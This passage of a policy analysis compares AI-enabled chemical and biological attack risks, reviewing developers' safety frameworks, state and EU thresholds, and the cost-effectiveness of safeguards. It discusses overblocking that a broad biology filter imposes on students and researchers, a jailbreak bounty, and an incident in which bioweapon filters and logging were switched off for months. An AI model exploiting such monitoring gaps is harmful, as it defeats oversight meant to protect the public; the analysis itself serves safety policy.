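Some people may be very sceptical of the most extreme scenarios. A sensible check is to repeat the ranking without them, for example by capping the deaths from any epidemic at 10 million. If the order changes, the original ranking depends on the events we know least about and deserves little trust. In the worked comparison, the order stays the same because most of the expected deaths come from epidemics of a size that has occurred naturally.

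### When chemical risk comes close

The next table applies the measures to the estimates with AI. For chemical attacks, it uses the upper end of the range, including one attack per century on the scale of Bhopal. For biological attacks, it counts only epidemics, with a 1.1% yearly chance and 2.5 million deaths. The row for the number of attacks is an exception, as it also includes biological attempts that fail to start an epidemic.

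| Measure | Biological | Chemical | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events a year with at least 10,000 deaths | 0.011 | 0 | Biological, with no finite ratio |
| Deaths to the power 1.2 | 533,000 | 380 | Biological, 1,400 to 1 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of years | 2.5 million | 3,900 | Biological, 640 to 1 |
| Expected deaths a year | 28,000 | 142 | Biological, 200 to 1 |
| Deaths to the power 0.8 | 1,470 | 70 | Biological, 21 to 1 |
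| Deaths in the median year | 0 | about 80 | Chemical |
| Number of attacks a year | 0.056 | 10.6 | Chemical, 190 to 1 |

The ratio for expected deaths is higher here than the 105 in the worked comparison because the table compares totals, not only what AI adds, and uses the larger biological figure. The gap between biological and chemical risk narrows as the measure gives less weight to the size of an attack. The two risks become equal when the deaths in each attack are raised to a power of about 0.55, but few people would accept that weighting, because it counts a million deaths in one epidemic the same as 2,000 separate killings.

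Moderate changes to several assumptions could still bring the totals close. With a power of 0.8 and a tenth of Righetti's probability, the biological total would be only about twice the chemical one. If expected deaths are the measure, the same reduction in probability leaves it 20 times as large.

The measures that rank chemical attacks first have legitimate uses. A poison centre deciding how many staff it needs next year should look at the number of attacks and the toll in a typical year, and would gain little from staffing for a one-in-a-hundred epidemic. But a company deciding which dangerous knowledge its model should withhold has to consider everyone the model might harm over many years, including atypical ones.

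## How AI developers and laws rank the two risks

AI developers generally rank biological attacks as a greater risk than chemical ones, while the main laws name both kinds of weapon and apply the same threshold to each. The developers' ranking matches the worked comparison. However, many of the thresholds leave out much of the harm from chemical attacks, and a ranking by total harm isn't enough to determine where a company should spend additional money.

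### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic explained its ranking in its February 2026 Risk Report. It argued that a pandemic would do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if few people try to start one. It also argued that AI could remove obstacles of knowledge and skill, which might lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

Anthropic thought chemical weapons were less likely than biological weapons to cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to do that much harm, which would give others a chance to detect them first. Anthropic said it would keep examining chemical threats, and it trains its models to refuse to help with either kind of weapon.

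Anthropic's argument measures the two risks differently. For biology, it used expected harm, multiplying a small number of attempts by a very large toll. For chemistry, it used a tail-focused measure, asking whether the total would reach a catastrophic level. Using expected harm for both would still rank biology first, because in the worked comparison AI adds about 100 times as many deaths from biological attacks as from chemical ones, even at the upper end of the chemical range. Anthropic therefore doesn't need the detection argument to justify that ranking.

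The detection argument also depends on what "catastrophic" means. Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems." California law uses it for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The deadliest chemical attack in the Global Terrorism Database killed 200 people, so a chemical attack can meet California's definition without being part of a series.

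Anthropic puts biology first, and this affects how it tests its safeguards. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new, general way past the filters that block dangerous answers, and all eight questions in that programme are about biology. It worries most about methods that keep working for weeks or months, because it expects a non-expert making a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over that time. This assumption fits a virus better than a simple chemical attack, which might need less help. Anthropic acknowledges that short exchanges could also help an attacker. It tries to block those too, but is less confident about how much its filters reduce that risk.

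### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The focus is still on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Thezvi agrees with this choice and calls a chemical attack terrible but a much smaller threat.

The expected-harm reasoning also remains, and now includes an estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. This is consistent with estimates Anthropic cited in February, which put lost economic output at $13.8 trillion and future losses from disrupted schooling at $10 trillion to $17 trillion. One percent of the total is about $240 billion to $310 billion a year, excluding deaths.

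The August report also estimates the chance that a well-resourced group, such as a state programme, creates and uses a new weapon much worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, the report gives each group a 1–10% chance of trying and a 1–10% chance of succeeding if it tries. A finished weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying the three gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. The overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would match about ten such groups.

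Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If that means ten times as many deaths, and COVID-19 caused 7 million, the toll would be 70 million. Multiplying this toll by the odds above gives a rough expected harm of 350 to 140,000 deaths a year. Even the lower figure exceeds 142, the upper estimate for all chemical attacks with AI. But part of this biological risk would exist without AI, so the figures don't measure how much risk AI adds. thezvi considers some of the inputs too low, partly because Anthropic believes that secret weapons programmes exist.

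thezvi discusses the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in detail without mentioning the argument about detecting a series of chemical attacks. The February version is therefore the one to test.

### Whom detection protects

Suppose a group kills 100 people in each chemical attack, and the police have a 10% chance of stopping the group after each one. To kill 10,000 people, the group would have to escape 99 times in a row. The chance of that is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 1 in 34,000, so detection makes a death toll that large very unlikely.

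Detection protects much less against smaller campaigns. With a 10% chance of being stopped after each attack, the group would carry out ten attacks on average and kill 1,000 people. If the police had a 50% chance of stopping it each time, it would still carry out two attacks on average and kill 200. Detection can prevent later attacks, but it comes too late for the victims of the first. An analyst who counts deaths below the level of a catastrophe can therefore use the chance of detection to lower the estimate of chemical harm, but not to leave that harm out.

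The calculation also assumes that the same people carry out every attack. If 100 unconnected attackers each killed 100 people, the total would again be 10,000, but arresting each attacker afterwards would not prevent the other attacks. Detection would help only if it led to a change that hindered the remaining attackers, such as a developer fixing a weakness in a model they were all using. A developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

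If the harm came from a single very large attack, such as one on the scale of the Bhopal disaster, there would be no later attacks to prevent. Anthropic says it treats both chemical and biological weapons as a priority partly because there may be no early warning signs. This is consistent with its detection argument only if the warning comes from the first attacks in a series.

Developers might notice an attacker's requests before an attack, but their monitoring can fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), between May 2025 and April 2026 Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious chats, so nobody could find them later without searching the raw transcripts.

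Anthropic eventually had an AI search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the model. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk in the real world. It still changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks similar gaps are more likely.

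The incident involved biological filters, not chemical attacks, but it shows a general weakness in relying on repeated chances to detect someone. More attempts give more chances of detection only while the monitoring works. If a company has a 50% chance of noticing each of ten attempts, and the chances are independent, it will miss all ten about 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the monitoring is switched off, it will miss all ten about 5% of the time.

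Anthropic had also reduced its offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they happen, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. Offline monitoring can use more time and computing power than filters that must respond at once, so it may be better at spotting a series of attempts. Without it, police, hospitals and suppliers have to do more of the detection.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

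AI companies publish frameworks that describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. Anthropic noted in 2025 that every framework from a leading AI company mentions biological risk. Fewer frameworks include a numerical minimum for severe harm.

Companies often revise these documents, so the version matters. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. In May it changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, The Next Web reports.

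The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from one incident, so read literally, it would cover a series of chemical attacks that killed 2,000 people in total. At the recorded average of four deaths per attack, that would take 500 attacks.

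OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category. By the company's written definition, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats of either kind. But when OpenAI first applied that level, to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it described the threshold as helping a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it would prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe.

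This works well as a warning if a model becomes dangerous in biology before chemistry, or in both at once, but it would miss a model that became dangerous in chemistry first. For models that OpenAI already treats as High, the more important question is how well the protections work against chemical misuse.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. It sets an alert level for models whose help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale." This comes closer to measuring expected harm than the other frameworks do, because many attacks could add up to a severe total. But Google DeepMind gives no number for "severe", and the phrase could also refer to the size of each attack.

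Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in 2025, lists three catastrophic outcomes involving chemical or biological weapons. One is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons of either kind to people with low or moderate skill. The other two involve only high-impact biological weapons. Meta therefore ranks chemical attacks below the worst biological ones, but it doesn't give a number of deaths.

### Thresholds in law

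California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One way a model can contribute is by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical or biological weapon.

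New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not require them to come from one incident, so several smaller attacks might have counted together. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the definition into line with California's by halving the threshold and requiring all the deaths or injuries to come from a single incident. The law therefore covers more medium-sized attacks but does not cover a series of small ones.

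The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must assess whether their models make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks much easier or more harmful. The code sets no minimum number of deaths for these attacks. Developers must also report serious incidents involving their models, including any that cause a single death.

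| Document | Smallest harm it counts | Must it come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe scale", with no number | Not stated |
| Meta's framework | A catastrophic outcome, with no number | Not stated |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
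| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California's | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No minimum for risk assessment, and one death for incident reports | No |

### What the thresholds leave out

A rule that measures harm per incident can exclude attacks that together harm many people. Seven chemical attacks in a year, each with the average recorded toll, would kill or injure 259 people in total, but none would reach California's threshold, even if every injury were serious.

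However, the rule excludes a larger share of attacks than of deaths, because a few large attacks cause much of the harm. The upper chemical estimate with AI is 142 deaths a year, and this table shows how many of them come from attacks large enough to count:

| Minimum size of one attack | Chemical deaths counted per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One death | 142 | 100% |
| More than 50 deaths | At least 58 | At least 41% |
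| Thousands of deaths | 38 | 27% |
| 10,000 deaths | 0 | 0% |

The second row includes both the assumed attack that kills 200 people once a decade and the assumed Bhopal-scale attack once a century. Only the Bhopal-scale attack would kill thousands. Even the smallest epidemic in Righetti's central range, with 100,000 deaths, would count in every row. California's threshold therefore gives developers a reason to consider chemical attacks, while a threshold in the thousands gives them little reason to consider any smaller than an industrial-scale disaster.

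A safeguard can also protect people from attacks that fall below the threshold. For example, a filter built to prevent an attack on a crowd may also stop someone from poisoning a family. The greater danger is that a developer never tests whether its model could help someone use a particular weapon, because that weapon is missing from the list of risks.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended that governments require developers to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make these risks worse. Chemical weapons are not on the list. Anthropic chose risks whose harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change.

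The same proposal recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which does cover chemical weapons. If a model's help led to a chemical attack that killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it within 15 days, but would not have had to test the model for chemical risks beforehand.

Omitting chemical weapons could matter more if a federal law replaced state rules. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's proposal, and then only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risks. A federal law with the same four categories might meet that condition, and could then override California's requirement to assess chemical risks even though nobody had argued that it was unnecessary. Adding chemical weapons to the federal list would prevent this and require little extra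 work, since Anthropic already has experts test its models on chemistry.

### The call for rebalancing

Hersman and Nelson argue that AI companies pay too much attention to one scenario, a lone attacker who uses a virus, and too little to terrorist groups, states and other weapons. They want safety systems to cover attacks that are less apocalyptic but more probable, and that could still kill many people and spread chaos.

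Comparing expected harm supports giving some weight to the more probable attacks, but their greater probability doesn't by itself justify equal attention. Hersman and Nelson give no figures for how much attention should shift toward them.

Hersman and Nelson suggest that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI may be rehearsing for a later biological one. If so, watching for chemical misuse could also prevent epidemics. Suppose one in twenty people who would later attack with a virus first asks a model about chemical weapons, and monitoring leads to the arrest of one in five of those. That would stop 1% of the attacks with a virus and prevent 120 of the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds on the biological side, slightly more than the 114 it adds at most on the chemical side. Even a rare link between the two could therefore double the value of chemical monitoring.

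There is little evidence that attackers rehearse with chemical weapons before trying biological ones. Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Tokyo subway attack, turned to sarin after its attempts with biological agents failed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a group's interest in either type of weapon can be a warning about the other.

The warning would also have to stand out from many false alarms. When Anthropic searched its contractors' chats, none of the 62 high-risk transcripts from outside its own teams and testing exercises was clearly concerning. People who might attack with a virus are extremely rare, so nearly everyone who asks an alarming question about chemicals has another reason. A system that reported all of them would overwhelm the police, while one with a higher threshold for reporting could miss the few who might attack.

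Hersman and Nelson also want governments and companies to share information through partnerships staffed by people with security clearances. Combining governments' secret intelligence about would-be attackers with companies' data about suspicious users could improve estimates of how many people try each kind of attack. Better counts could raise the estimates for both kinds, so it isn't clear that they would strengthen the case for chemical safeguards.

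### Separate tests for chemistry

A company can test a model's chemistry abilities separately without deciding that chemical attacks are as harmful as biological ones. The technical steps are different, as Hersman and Nelson point out, so a model's virology score is weak evidence of what it can do in chemistry. In February they complained that companies published tests on pandemics but not on chemical attacks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, however, includes a short section on chemistry.

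Test questions about a fixed list of toxic chemicals mostly measure what a model remembers. Someone trying to misuse chemistry would gain more from a model that could plan unfamiliar work or explain why an experiment had failed. Chemists also rely on images and instrument readings, so a text-only test can miss useful skills. If most test writers are biologists, they may not notice these gaps.

Chemicals don't reproduce and experts are scarce, which is a good reason to spend less on chemical tests than on biological ones. But biological tests can't substitute for chemical ones, because the two measure different abilities.

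Chemical tests are also justified even if no chemical attack could do as much harm as the worst biological attack. A chemical that is manageable in a laboratory can become much more dangerous in large amounts, so help with increasing production is worth testing separately. Targeted killings are another concern, because the murder of a few officials could harm a whole country despite the small number of deaths.

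### Harm prevented per unit of effort

Even a reliable ranking of total harm would not tell a company how to divide its budget. A large risk may already have strong protections, or it may be very hard to reduce, while a smaller one may have a cheap remedy that nobody has tried. A better guide is how many deaths each additional dollar prevents:

deaths prevented per dollar = *H* × *r*/*c*

*H* is the number of deaths AI would add each year with existing safeguards in place, *r* is the share of those deaths that a new safeguard would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the new safeguard.

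Suppose a company's biological safeguards already prevent 90% of the 12,000 deaths AI would add, leaving 1,200. It has no chemical safeguards, and AI adds 114 deaths a year through chemical attacks, the upper end of the range. Biological risk is still more than ten times as large. Because the company has already taken the easy steps in biology, each additional $10 million spent there prevents only 2% of the remaining biological deaths, while each $10 million spent on chemistry prevents half of the remaining chemical deaths. These percentages and costs are invented.

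| Use of $10 million | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|
| First block on chemistry | 57 |
| Second block on chemistry | 28.5 |
| First block on biology | 24 |
| Second block on biology | 23.5 |
| Third block on chemistry | 14 |

The company should spend the first two blocks ($20 million) on chemistry, even though it is the smaller risk. It should spend the next 26 ($260 million) on biology, because each of them would prevent more deaths than a third block on chemistry.

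Different starting points would change the order. If the company had no biological safeguards, the first block on biology would prevent 240 deaths, and biology would come first. If AI added only 28 deaths a year through chemical attacks, the first block on chemistry would prevent 14, fewer than the 24 for biology. Chemistry comes first in the original example only if AI adds more than 48 deaths a year through chemical attacks, and the evidence doesn't yet show whether it does.

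Safeguards do harm when they prevent useful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Such a block also keeps students and medical researchers from getting answers. A safeguard that prevented 24 deaths a year would do more harm than good if it delayed treatments that would have saved 30 lives a year. A similar block on chemistry could affect farmers, cleaners and pharmacists, so a narrow filter would probably be a better first step for chemistry.

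The benefit of blocking attackers also depends on what other companies do. Anthropic separates the risk that its own models add from the risk there would be if the whole industry behaved as it does. If half of the attackers one company blocks could get equally good help from another model, the block would prevent only half as many deaths as it would if no other model could help them. This changes which risk to spend on first only if good help from other models is easier to find for one kind of weapon than for the other.

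Some safeguards reduce both risks. Preventing the theft of a model, for example, keeps attackers from removing its protections against chemical and biological misuse, so the company should add the two benefits before dividing by the cost. Extending an existing biological filter to chemistry may cost much less than building a new one, so preventing even a modest number of deaths could justify the work.
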